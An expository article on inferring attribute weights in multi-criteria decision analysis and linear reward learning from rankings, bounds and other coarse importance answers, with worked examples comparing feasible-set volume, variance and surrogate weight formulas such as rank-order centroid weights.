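# Reasoning from partial and ordinal information about attribute weights

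## What attribute weights are and what an importance answer says about them

Multi-criteria decision analysis is the branch of decision theory and operations research that compares options on several attributes at once. A buyer might compare cars on price, fuel use and comfort, and a government might compare sites for a gas terminal on cost, environmental damage and the number of people living nearby. Many of its methods need a weight for each attribute, a number that fixes how much a gain on one is worth against a gain on another. Danielson (2023) notes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that people find these numbers hard to supply, especially when the attributes are many or unfamiliar. But they can often say easily which attributes matter, whether more of each is good or bad, and which matters most.

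The same difficulty arises in reward learning, where a machine learning system infers from people's behaviour or statements what they want an artificial agent to do. A person may know that collisions are bad and matter more than delay, but have no idea by what factor. An answer of this kind can narrow the choices more than it narrows the possible weights, because very different weights sometimes favour the same option.

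### The additive value model and the linear reward

An attribute is a measurable property of an option that can make it better or worse. The additive value model computes the value of an option *a* by scoring it on each attribute, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up:

v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is the option's score on attribute i, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, describe the usual convention, in which the worst level of an attribute scores 0, the best scores 100, and the weights sum to one. A score of 50 means that a level's value is halfway between the worst and the best, which need not be halfway in dollars or miles. So the scores already contain value judgements within each attribute, and the weights only have to convert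 between attributes. The model also assumes that ten more points of comfort add the same value to a cheap car as to an expensive one, and if that is false, no choice of weights can correct for it.

In reward learning the corresponding model is the linear reward

r = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

where φ is a list of features (the field's word for attributes) of a situation or a piece of behaviour, such as speed, distance to the car in front or whether a collision occurs, and θ is the list of reward weights. The total reward of a longer stretch of behaviour is the sum of r over its steps, so it is linear in θ as well.

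In both models, only the relative sizes of the weights affect which option comes out best, because doubling every weight doubles every value and leaves the options in the same order. Decision analysts fix the overall scale by making the weights sum to one, so four attributes leave three free numbers. In reward learning, if a statistical model treats a person's choices as noisy, with fewer mistakes when the reward difference is large, the overall size of θ reflects how reliably the person chooses, though not which options they prefer.

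The two fields treat the signs of weights differently. Decision analysts can require non-negative weights because they set each attribute's direction when they build the scores, for example by giving a low price a high score. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, point out that rescaling works even for an attribute whose best level is in the middle, such as room temperature, if the analyst measures desirability instead of degrees. Reward features are often raw sensor readings or counts that nobody has rescaled so that higher is better. A reward weight may therefore be negative, and its sign has to be learned. Weights that can be negative cannot always be scaled to sum to one (1 and −1 sum to zero), so researchers commonly fix the length of the weight vector θ instead.

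### Importance answers as constraints

An importance answer is any coarse statement about weights. The decision analyst's feasible weight set contains all weight vectors that agree with the answers so far. At first, this set contains every vector of non-negative weights that sum to one, and each answer adds a condition. In the table, attribute 1 is price, 2 is comfort and 3 is fuel use.

| Importance answer | Example | Constraint |
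|---|---|---|
| Sign | Collisions are bad | θⱼ ≤ 0 for the collision feature |
| Relevant subset | Only price and comfort matter | wⱼ = 0 for every other attribute j |
| Top attribute | Price matters most | w₁ ≥ wⱼ for every j |
| Full ranking | Price, then comfort, then fuel use | w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ |
| Partial ranking | Price matters more than comfort; no view on fuel use | w₁ ≥ w₂ |
| Tie | Comfort and fuel use matter equally | w₂ = w₃ |
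| Bound | Price makes up 30% to 50% of the total weight | 0.3 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.5 |
| Ratio bound | Price matters at least twice as much as comfort | w₁ ≥ 2w₂ |
| Ranking of weight differences | Price is further ahead of comfort than comfort is of fuel use | w₁ − w₂ ≥ w₂ − w₃ |

All of these constraints are linear in the weights, including the ratio bound once multiplied out. The set of feasible weights is therefore convex with flat sides. If two weight vectors are consistent with the answers, so is every mixture of them. Linear programming can find an option's highest and lowest values over the set. Further answers can only shrink the set, by amounts that vary greatly with the kind of answer. If the set becomes empty, the answers contradict each other.

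The analyst has to use judgement in some translations. A person who lists price and comfort may mean that fuel use is worth nothing, or may not have thought of it. Setting w₃ = 0 assumes the first, stronger meaning. Rankings of differences are less familiar, but people can produce something close to one by arranging cards. In a procedure that Danielson traces to Simos in 1990, the person sorts cards naming the criteria from least to most important and puts blank cards between two of them where the gap is larger.

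When weights can be negative, as in reward functions, "collisions matter more than delay" is a claim about magnitudes, |θ₁| ≥ |θ₂|. The set of weight vectors that satisfy it is not convex, because (2, 1) and (−2, 1) both satisfy it but their average (0, 1) does not. If the person also gives the sign of the more important feature's weight, the set becomes convex, which makes the ranking much easier to use. For example, if collisions are bad, the condition becomes −θ₁ ≥ |θ₂|, which gives a convex set whatever the sign of delay's weight.

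### Why importance means nothing definite without ranges

The answer "Cost matters more than comfort" in the table has no definite meaning on its own, because a weight is a value per unit of score, and whoever built the scale chose the size of the unit.

Suppose cost has weight 2 and comfort has weight 1, and the available options span 0.1 on the cost scale and 1 on the comfort scale. Going from the worst cost to the best adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to an option's value, while going from the worst comfort to the best adds 1 × 1 = 1. Comfort therefore has five times the influence of cost, despite having half the weight. If the analyst rescales both attributes to run from 0 to 1 over the available options, the weights must become 0.2 for cost and 1 for comfort. The order of the weights reverses even though the person's preferences have not changed.

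In an example from Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, a tenant choosing a flat values a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as much as a move from 15 miles to 5 miles from work. On the analyst's scales, the rent cut is worth 10 points and the shorter journey 50, so rent needs five times the weight of distance to make the two equal. If 15 and 5 miles had been the worst and best distances available, the shorter journey would have been worth the full 100 points, and rent would have needed ten times the weight, even though the tenant's preferences were the same.

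Weights must be converted so that a given change, say from 15 miles to 5, adds the same value whatever scale the analyst uses. When the range of an attribute shrinks from R to r and its scores are linear, the new weight is proportional to w × r/R. The analyst applies this to every attribute, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one again. Reward weights θ similarly depend on the units of measurement. The weight on a distance in metres is a thousandth of the weight on the same distance in kilometres, so a ranking of raw θ values partly reflects the choice of units.

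The standard remedy is swing weighting, which asks about concrete changes instead of "importance". A swing is the change in an attribute from its worst to its best level among the options considered. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes the steps. The person imagines a car with the worst available level on every attribute and chooses which attribute to raise to its best level first, then which to raise next, until all are ranked. The first swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the others against it, judging, for example, how much a rise in performance from 5 to 8 is worth compared with a rise in style from 4 to 7. The analyst then divides each rating by the total to get the weights. Someone who is unwilling to give ratings can stop after the ranking, which still has a definite meaning because it orders specific swings.

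### How badly people adjust to ranges

This matters in practice because the experiments mostly indicate that people do not account for attribute ranges without prompting when they judge importance.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had 24 psychology students weight six attributes of flats and six of sites for a gas plant, then weight them again after the range of one attribute in each problem had changed. They explicitly told the students to take ranges into account. Four students could not follow the procedure. The other 20 made 40 reassessments; 19 were in the right direction and one was the right size. The required changes were small, though, and random error could have obscured them.

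In the second experiment, cars differed only in fuel economy and weight. The students learned that the experimenter considered fuel economy twice as important, which gave attribute weights of 0.667 and 0.333. The experimenters then doubled every mileage figure. The correct response is to double the ratio of the attribute weights to 4 to 1, giving 0.8 and 0.2. Of 34 students, 24 answered that the weights should not change, and five gave the correct numbers. A second group, whom the experimenters told that a change was necessary, did worse. In that group, 14 students moved the weights the wrong way and 7 the right way, and most of the rest could not produce weights that summed to one. The wording may have confused the second group, as the two researchers concede, but it can't explain the first group's answers.

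Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) later varied the attribute ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* and found that people adjusted their weights too little under both methods tested. The shortfall was larger when people gave weight ratios directly than when a regression procedure produced the weights. They also introduced an index of range sensitivity, which divides the change people make in w/(1 − w) by the change that theory requires. It is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. According to Monat, their values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In the mileage problem, an index of 0.34 would mean moving the ratio from 2 to about 2.7 instead of 4.

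Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods in two experiments. Direct importance ratings were insensitive to range, while swing weights and trade-off judgements, in which people balance a change on one attribute against a change on another, responded significantly but still too little. Monat lists the index values as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer proposes that weights follow the ranges to the degree that the question makes people compare value differences across attributes. This fits the ordering of the three methods and is a good reason to prefer the swing question, even though it only partly solves the problem.

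The harm to decisions is harder to judge. In the first experiment of 1978, the students' faulty weights led to a different best option from the corrected weights in only 3 of 40 cases. Monat constructs an example in which the error does change the choice. Three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100, and a buyer puts 0.7 of the weight on price. Without correction, the cheapest car wins, although it is worst or joint worst on everything else. Full correction cuts the price weight to 0.18, and the best-equipped car wins easily. With an index of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weights, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. The risk is greatest for attributes that people care about a great deal but on which the options are nearly equal.

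Monat would rather drop the narrow ranges. The buyer names the prices they would consider terrible and excellent, based on experience rather than the cars on offer, and the importance weights refer to that wider scale. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had suggested something similar because people seem to have plausible ranges in mind. Von Nitzsch and Weber found no advantage in weights based on an intuitive range, but Monat replies that they never asked people for the ends of the scale. In his own test with 42 students and staff, swing weighting led 6 of them to rank a car above another that cost $100 more and was equal or slightly better in every other respect. Nobody did so with the wider scale. Monat counts the six as errors, which seems hasty, since a person may sensibly prefer $100 to one mile per gallon and a point of style. Still, any range can define a weight, provided that the person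 answering and the analyst computing the scores use the same one.

### Four cars

Stillwell and Edwards supply a small example with everything needed to try out importance answers. They drew random scores for eight cars on four unnamed attributes, A1 to A4, with higher scores better. Four of the cars drop out at once, because another car beats each of them on every attribute and no non-negative weights could favour them. These remain:

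| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37 | 77 | 99 | 96 |
| Car 3 | 89 | 85 | 28 | 63 |
| Car 7 | 2 | 81 | 29 | 0 |
| Car 8 | 5 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer's true weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the buyer cannot state these weights but can rank the attributes in the order A1, A2, A3, A4. This ranking gives the constraint w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ w₄. The true weights satisfy it with equality in two places, so they lie on the edge of the feasible weight set.

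The ranking also has to refer to the right ranges. Among all eight cars, A2 ran from 1 to 91, a swing worth 0.4 × 90 = 36 points of value, the largest of the four attributes. Among the four remaining cars, it runs only from 77 to 91, a swing worth 5.6 points, compared with 34.8 for A1, 9.9 for A3 and 9.6 for A4. A buyer who answered the swing question about these four cars would therefore rank A2 last. The order A1, A2, A3, A4 is correct for equal numbers of points on the original scales, so it applies to the table's scores without rescaling.

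## How much each kind of answer shrinks the set of possible weights

The buyer's ranking A1, A2, A3, A4 excludes most weight vectors, including all those that give A4 more than a quarter of the total, but it still leaves infinitely many. Different measures of how much an answer shrinks the set can give very different results. For example, an answer can remove most of the feasible weight set and still leave the largest weight almost as uncertain as before.

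### The shape of the set

With three attributes, the non-negative weights that sum to one form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one attribute. Four attributes give a tetrahedron. With n attributes, the shape is a simplex, which has n corners. It has n − 1 dimensions because the other weights determine the last one.

A full ranking w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ cuts out a smaller simplex, which also has n corners. The first corner puts all the weight on the top attribute, the second splits it equally between the top two, and the last gives every attribute the same weight. In general, at the k-th corner the first k attributes get 1/k each and the rest get nothing. These are the corners because every weight vector that fits the ranking is a mixture of them in exactly one way. The k-th corner's share of the mixture is λₖ = k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁), with wₙ₊₁ = 0. These shares are non-negative because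 the weights follow the ranking, and they add up to w₁ + … + wₙ = 1. The buyer's true weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) have λ = (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4), so they are 60% of (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and 40% of equal weights.

Paelinck's theorem characterises this set, and *An elementary proof of Paelinck’s theorem on the convex hull* (1991) gives a simpler proof. Llamazares (2024), in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights*, uses a more general rule that goes back to Carrizosa and colleagues in 1995. It applies when the n constraints can be written as Aw ≥ 0, where A is a square matrix whose inverse has no negative entries. The corners of the set are then the columns of that inverse, each divided by the sum of its entries. The rule also covers chains of ratio bounds and rankings of weight differences.

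### Volume and bits

Four attributes have 4! = 24 possible orders, and each order has its own region of the simplex. Relabelling the attributes turns any region into any other, so all the regions have the same volume. They overlap only where weights tie, and those points take up no volume. A full ranking of n attributes therefore keeps 1/n! of the simplex, and by the same symmetry, naming the top attribute keeps 1/n. For any purely ordinal answer, the remaining share is the number of orders consistent with it divided by n!.

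Reward weights can be negative, so measuring how much their signs reveal requires a starting space that includes negative weights. If that space is unchanged by flipping the sign of any coordinate, as the set of all vectors θ of length one is, the 2ⁿ combinations of signs divide it into equal parts, and knowing all the signs leaves 1/2ⁿ of it. In decision analysis, learning the signs removes nothing, because the attributes are already scored so that higher is better.

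Bits are a convenient unit for measuring how much an answer shrinks the set of possible weights. An answer that keeps a share p of the set's volume gives log₂(1/p) bits, so one that halves the volume gives one bit.

| Answer | Share kept | Bits, n = 4 | Bits, n = 7 | Bits, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 1/n! | 4.6 | 12.3 | 21.8 |
| Top attribute | 1/n | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| All signs | 1/2ⁿ | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

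A ranking of the weights gives slightly more information than their signs when there are four features and more than twice as much when there are ten, though ranking ten weights takes far more effort than stating their signs. Someone who states ten signs and also ranks the ten weights by magnitude supplies 31.8 bits in total, because signs and magnitudes are independent in a fully symmetric space.

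People can also give looser ordinal answers. *Rank Inclusion in Criteria Hierarchies* (Salo and Punkka, 2005) lets a person name a group of attributes that contains the most important one, or assign a group of attributes to a range of ranks. Out of ten attributes, "the most important is either cost or quality" keeps 2/10 of the volume (2.3 bits), and "cost is among the three most important" keeps 3/10 (1.7 bits). Such answers can make the set non-convex. With four attributes, cost and quality first, the weights (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0) both fit the first answer, but their average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0), gives the third attribute the largest weight.

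### A ranking as a set of comparisons

Ranking attribute i above attribute j means choosing i's swing over j's. When scores run from 0 to 1, the two swings differ in value by wᵢ − wⱼ. A ranking of ten attributes therefore settles 45 such choices, one for each pair.

A full ranking of n attributes has n! possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂(n!) bits. For ten attributes the maximum is 21.8 bits, equivalent to 21.8 yes-or-no comparisons if every answer were correct and every question split the remaining possibilities in half. The ranking settles all 45 pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than 45 bits because the comparisons overlap. If A1 beats A2 and A2 beats A3, then A1 must beat A3. Even without such a chain, the answers are partly predictable. Once A1 has beaten A2, it also beats A3 in two thirds of the remaining orders, so that second result adds only 0.58 bits. A ranking reaches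 the maximum only if all orders were equally likely beforehand, so it carries less information if everyone already knew that safety would come first.

Real comparisons also provide less information than ideal ones, because people make mistakes. If a person answers an evenly balanced question correctly 90% of the time, each answer provides 0.53 bits instead of 1. Rankings contain mistakes too, and a single misunderstanding about the swing of one attribute can put several pairs in the wrong order.

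In reward learning, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses volume to choose questions. The system shows a person two trajectories of a simulated car and asks which is better and which of seven features was most responsible. The feature question is close to a swing question for that pair, because the model multiplies each weight by the difference between the two trajectories on that feature. The system scores each question by the expected share of its belief about the weights that the answer will remove. If every answer were correct and all answers were equally likely, a comparison would remove 1/2 and a feature answer 6/7. The gap is much wider under information gain, an alternative score the paper mentions, at 1 bit against 2.8. The paper also tests the learned weights by regret, which measures narrowing through its effect on behaviour.

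Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017), in *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems*, also look for the comparison that reduces uncertainty most, but they aim to reach a single recommended option in as few questions as possible. They can reach that recommendation while the weights are still very uncertain.

### Bounds and ratio bounds

Numerical answers can shrink the set of possible weights as much as ordinal ones, or more. The condition w₁ ≥ a shrinks the simplex by a factor of 1 − a in every direction, so it keeps (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ of the volume. With four attributes, the statement that A1 has 30% to 50% of the weight keeps 0.7³ − 0.5³ = 0.218 of the volume, which corresponds to 2.2 bits of information. With ten attributes, the same statement gives 4.7 bits, because the average weight is then only 0.1 and a weight above 0.3 is unusual.

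A ratio bound wᵢ ≥ r·wⱼ keeps 1/(1 + r) of the set of possible weights, whatever the number of attributes. This follows from the standard fact, stated in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019), that drawing n independent values from an exponential distribution and dividing each by their total gives weights spread evenly over the simplex. The division leaves the ratio of two weights unchanged, and the chance that one exponential value is at least r times another is 1/(1 + r). "At least as important" keeps 1/2 of the set, "at least twice as important" keeps 1/3, and "at least four times as important" keeps 1/5.

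For a chain of bounds, the share of the volume that remains is the determinant of the matrix whose columns are the corners. If that matrix has only zeros below the diagonal, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. For a ranking of four attributes, this gives 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24, as before. Llamazares discusses the stronger chain w₁ ≥ 2w₂ ≥ 3w₃ ≥ 4w₄, which has the corners (1, 0, 0, 0), (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0), (6/11, 3/11, 2/11, 0) and (12/25, 6/25, 4/25, 3/25). It keeps 1 × 1/3 × 2/11 × 3/25, about 1/138, or 7.1 bits. Ranking the differences as well as the weights, so that w₁ − w₂ ≥ w₂ − w₃ ≥ w₃ − w₄ ≥ w₄, keeps 1/180, or 7.5 bits.

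Both sets exclude the buyer's true weights, in which A1 and A2 are equal. An analyst who took "A1 first, A2 second" to mean a clear lead for A1 would gain about two and a half bits over the plain ranking but rule out the true weights, and no contradiction would reveal the mistake. Groups have another reason to stop at a plain ranking. Members who disagree about the numbers may still agree on an order (Punkka, 2012, *Rank-based information in multiattribute decision and efficiency analysis*).

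### Why volume misleads

An answer can exclude most of the possible weight vectors by volume and still leave vectors that are far apart. With four attributes, a full ranking excludes 23/24 of the volume, but the remaining set stretches from (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (1, 0, 0, 0), so the top weight can still be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

The variance of the weights measures this spread, given a probability distribution over the simplex. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which regions of equal volume are equally likely. Before any answer, each of the n weights has variance (n − 1)/(n²(n + 1)). For n = 4, each weight has a variance of 0.0375 and a standard deviation of 0.194, and the four variances sum to 0.150.

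The corners make it easy to find the variance after a ranking. The top weight is w₁ = λ₁ + λ₂/2 + λ₃/3 + λ₄/4, and the λs are themselves uniform on a simplex, because the mixing formula is linear and shrinks every region by the same factor. So each λ has variance 0.0375. Since the four sum to a constant, each pair has covariance −0.0375/3 = −0.0125. The squares of the coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 sum to 1.424. Their products over all ordered pairs of different coefficients sum to 2.917. Therefore

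Var(w₁) = 0.0375 × 1.424 − 0.0125 × 2.917 = 0.0169,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.130. The same calculation yields 0.0065, 0.0044 and 0.0023 for the other three weights. The four variances sum to 0.030, a fifth of the original value.

CrowdMath (2018), in *The Broken Stick Project*, a research project by high school students, derives the general formula for a stick broken at n − 1 random points. The sorted lengths of the pieces have the same distribution as ranked weights under a uniform prior. With both sums running from i = k to n, the variance of the k-th largest is

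Var(wₖ) = [n·Σ(1/i²) − (Σ1/i)²] / (n²(n + 1)).

Part of the gap between a 24-fold fall in volume and a 5-fold fall in variance comes from the units. Halving a solid's length, width and height divides its volume by eight but the variance by only four. If the ranking shrank the tetrahedron evenly in all directions, the variance would fall 8.3-fold. It actually falls less because the ranking set is long and narrow, with one corner far from the other three.

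The next table applies several possible answers to the buyer's four attributes. All of them are true of the buyer's weights.

| What the buyer has said | Share kept | Bits | Range of A1's weight | Its standard deviation | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.194 | 0.150 |
| A1 matters most | 1/4 | 2.0 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.130 | 0.052 |
| Full ranking | 1/24 | 4.6 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.130 | 0.030 |
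| Ranking, and A2 matters at least twice as much as A3 | 1/60 | 5.9 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| Ranking, and A1 has at most half the weight | 1/48 | 5.6 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.012 |

Naming the top attribute gives as much information about the top weight as the full ranking does. The ranking's other 2.6 bits only order A2, A3 and A4. In the last row, the statement that A1 has at most half the weight adds exactly one bit to the ranking, yet it reduces the standard deviation of the top weight more than the ranking's 4.6 bits did, because it removes the long end of the set. An analyst who picked questions by volume alone would prefer the statement about A2 and A3, which adds more bits but reduces that standard deviation much less.

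The discrepancy grows with the number of attributes. With ten, a ranking divides the volume by 3.6 million, but the summed variance only falls from 0.082 to 0.011, and the standard deviation of the top weight from 0.090 to 0.079. The small fall in standard deviation understates the ranking's value, because the ranking also raises the expected top weight from 0.10 to 0.29, so the standard deviation drops from 90% of the mean to 27%. The expected weights after a ranking are the rank-order centroid weights, which analysts also use in place of the true weights. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, note that the method extends to partial rankings.

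Variances also depend on the prior much more than bits do. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) explains that the uniform prior belongs to the Dirichlet family, which has a parameter α for each attribute. Setting every α to 1 gives the uniform prior, and larger equal values favour nearly equal weights. With α = 5 for each of four attributes, the summed variance is 0.036 before any answers, not much more than a ranking leaves under the uniform prior. A ranking still removes 23/24 of the probability, because the prior treats all attributes alike. The uniform prior also carries an assumption about how unequal the weights are. Pinelis (2019), in *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*, shows that the largest of n random pieces of an interval averages about ln n times the mean piece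 when n is large, so an analyst who uses a uniform prior for many attributes assumes that the top weight averages about ln n times the mean weight.

Most combinations of answers have no simple formula for volumes and variances, so analysts estimate them by drawing random weights. *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) describes the usual method, which is to draw n − 1 numbers between 0 and 1, sort them and take the gaps as weights. The program sorts the weights to match a ranking. It enforces other constraints by discarding draws that violate them, which becomes slow when the feasible weight set is small. *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis* (Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that instead moves through the feasible set in random steps and works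 for any mixture of linear constraints. Successive points are similar, so the program keeps only about one point in (n − 1)³, or one in 729 for ten attributes.

### Answers that leave no volume

The answer "only price, comfort and fuel use matter" sets every other weight to zero. With ten attributes, this shrinks the set of possible weights from a nine-dimensional simplex to a triangle, which has no nine-dimensional volume. Measured in bits of volume, the answer would provide infinite information, which is plainly wrong because the three remaining weights are still unknown.

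Softening the answer does not help, because the result then depends almost entirely on a tolerance that nobody stated. The answer is worth 25 bits if the other seven attributes together may have up to 5% of the weight, but 41 bits if they may have only 1%.

If a person says which three of ten attributes matter, we can measure the information in that answer by counting subsets. There are 120 ways to choose three attributes from ten, so if all are equally likely, the answer is worth log₂(120) = 6.9 bits. If the person also ranks the three, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible answers, which gives 9.5 bits. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 21.8 bits of a full ranking, because the count assumes that exactly three attributes matter, which has zero probability under a uniform prior over the simplex. The count also omits a large part of the benefit, which is that only two free weights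 remain instead of nine.

Ties have the same effect. If the buyer says that A1 and A2 matter equally, A3 and A4 matter equally, and the first pair matters more, the possible weights form a line from (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) to equal weights. The only unknown is the weight of A1, which lies between 0.25 and 0.5. An exact trade-off also removes one dimension because, as Punkka explains, two options that a person judges equally good give an equation for the ratio of two weights. Three independent equations of this kind fix all four weights, if the person can judge the options to be exactly equal.

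### Contradictory answers

Each added constraint brings a risk that no set of weights will satisfy them all. Suppose the buyer says that each attribute is at least 12 percentage points ahead of the next and that A4 has at least 12%. Each statement is reasonable, but together they require weights of at least 48%, 36%, 24% and 12%, which sum to 120%. Under the condition Llamazares gives for such sets, the required gap cannot exceed 10 points with four attributes. At exactly 10 points, only the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) remain.

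Contradictory answers do not always empty the set of possible weights. If the buyer ranks A1 above A2, A2 above A3 and A3 above A1, three equal weights satisfy the constraints w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ w₁. If the buyer says that A1 matters at least twice as much as A2, A2 at least twice as much as A3, and A3 more than A1, the only solution gives these three attributes zero weight and puts all the weight on A4, which the buyer never mentioned. A program that only checks whether the set is empty would accept both sets of answers. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) uses a stricter test, which requires each "more than" to hold by at least a positive margin ε. Linear programming can find the largest possible ε, which is no greater than zero in both examples.

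*Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) describes two ways to handle contradictions. The analyst can collect all the answers first and then ask the person to change or withdraw some until the rest agree. Software can find the smallest number of statements to remove, but this may delete the ones the person is most sure of. In the example with 12-point gaps, dropping either the minimum for A4 or A1's lead over A2 resolves the contradiction, and there is no arithmetic reason to prefer one over the other. Dropping A1's lead permits the weights (0.28, 0.36, 0.24, 0.12), which reverse the order of the two most important attributes.

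The alternative is to prevent contradictions by showing the person, before each new question, which answers are still possible. After the buyer's ranking, the program would report that A2 can have at most 1/2 of the weight, A3 at most 1/3 and A4 at most 1/4. This keeps the set from becoming empty, but if the ranking was wrong, the limits make later answers fit the mistake. Salo and Hämäläinen also note that more precise answers settle more choices between options but are more likely to conflict. The probabilistic model that Basu and colleagues use avoids empty sets when it allows for mistakes, because an answer makes some weights less likely without excluding them.

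## Formulas that turn a ranking into numbers

An analyst who wants one score per option has to pick a single set of weights from the many that agree with the buyer's ranking. Surrogate weights are weights that a formula computes from coarse information, usually the ranks alone. With four attributes, the common formulas give the top attribute anywhere from 0.39 to 0.52 of the total weight. Most of this variation comes from different assumptions about how unequal people's weights tend to be, which can't be inferred from a ranking.

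### Rank-order centroid weights

The ranking set has n corners, and at the k-th corner the first k attributes share the weight equally. Attribute i therefore gets nothing at the corners before the i-th, then 1/i, 1/(i + 1) and so on down to 1/n. Rank-order centroid (ROC) weights are the average of the corners:

wᵢ = (1/n) Σ 1/j, with the sum running from j = i to n.

For four attributes, w₁ = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.521. Dropping the first term of the sum each time gives w₂ = 0.271, w₃ = 0.146 and w₄ = 0.063.

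Rank order centroid weights are also the mean weights under a uniform prior over the weight vectors consistent with the ranking. Each such vector is a mixture of the corners, with shares λ that sum to 1. A uniform prior on the vectors makes the shares uniform too, so by symmetry each share averages 1/n, and the mean weight vector is the equal mixture of the corners. Roszkowska (2013), in *Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods*, works through the case of two attributes, where the top weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1 and therefore averages 0.75.

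An option's value is linear in the weights, so its score under ROC weights equals its expected score over the whole ranking set. If the uniform prior is right, choosing the option with the highest ROC score minimises expected regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best option. Llamazares cites Kunsch and Ishizaka's related result that scores computed at the centroid have the smallest average squared error.

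With ROC weights based on the buyer's ranking, car 3 scores 77.4 and car 2 scores 60.6. Car 3's lead of 16.8 points is somewhat larger than its 13.6-point lead under the buyer's true weights.

Two other justifications for ROC weights are wrong. Roszkowska writes that they minimise the maximum error of each weight, which is true for two attributes but not for more. With four, the top weight can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 1, so the guess that minimises the maximum error is the midpoint, 0.625, whereas the ROC weight is 0.521. Danielson connects the centroid with maximum entropy, reasoning that someone who knows only the order should assume weights that are as spread out as possible. But the weight vector with the highest entropy is the most even one, and the ranking w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ w₄ permits equal weights. The maximum-entropy weights are therefore 0.25 each. These make no use of the ranking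 and put car 2 ahead by 11 points. The confusion probably arises because ROC weights are the mean of the uniform distribution over the ranking set, and that distribution does have maximum entropy.

Anyone who programs these formulas should also check that the weights add up to one, because some surveys misprint the limits of the sums. Danielson's survey starts the ROC sum at j = 1 for every attribute, which would give each of the four attributes a weight of 0.521. *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) prints the ROC formula correctly but starts the denominators of two other formulas at j = i instead of j = 1. As printed, its rank-sum formula would give weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.67 and 1, with the largest weight going to the least important attribute.

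### SMARTER

Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, built ROC weights into a complete procedure called SMARTER. It needs only a ranking of the swings, whereas SMARTS uses swing weighting with ratings. In SMARTER, the analyst scores the options on each attribute, removes any option that another one beats on every attribute, asks the person to rank the swings, assigns ROC weights to the ranks and adds up the weighted scores.

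The result depends on which options define the swings. If the analyst asks about the ranges that remain after removing the four inferior cars, the buyer's order becomes A1, A3, A4, A2. With each attribute rescaled from 0 to 100 over the remaining four cars, ROC weights give car 3 a lead of 10.3 points. The buyer's true weights, converted to the same scales, give it a lead of 22.7. So ROC weights overstate car 3's lead on the original scales and understate it on the new ones, although the buyer's preferences are the same. This happens because true weights change in proportion when a range changes, while surrogate weights change only in jumps, when two attributes swap ranks.

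### Other formulas and the reasons for them

The table shows the weights that several formulas give the buyer's four attributes, and car 3's resulting lead over car 2 in points.

| Formula | Weight of rank i is proportional to | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Car 3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −11.0 |
| Equal ratio, s = 0.716 | sⁱ⁻¹ | 0.385 | 0.276 | 0.198 | 0.141 | 3.6 |
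| Rank sum | n + 1 − i | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 5.7 |
| Sum reciprocal | 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n | 0.436 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.109 | 8.4 |
| Rank reciprocal | 1/i | 0.480 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 11.6 |
| ROC | 1/i + … + 1/n | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 | 16.8 |
| Rank exponent, z = 2 | (n + 1 − i)ᶻ | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 19.6 |
| Buyer's true weights | | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 13.6 |

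Every formula that uses the ranking picks car 3, but the lead varies fivefold.

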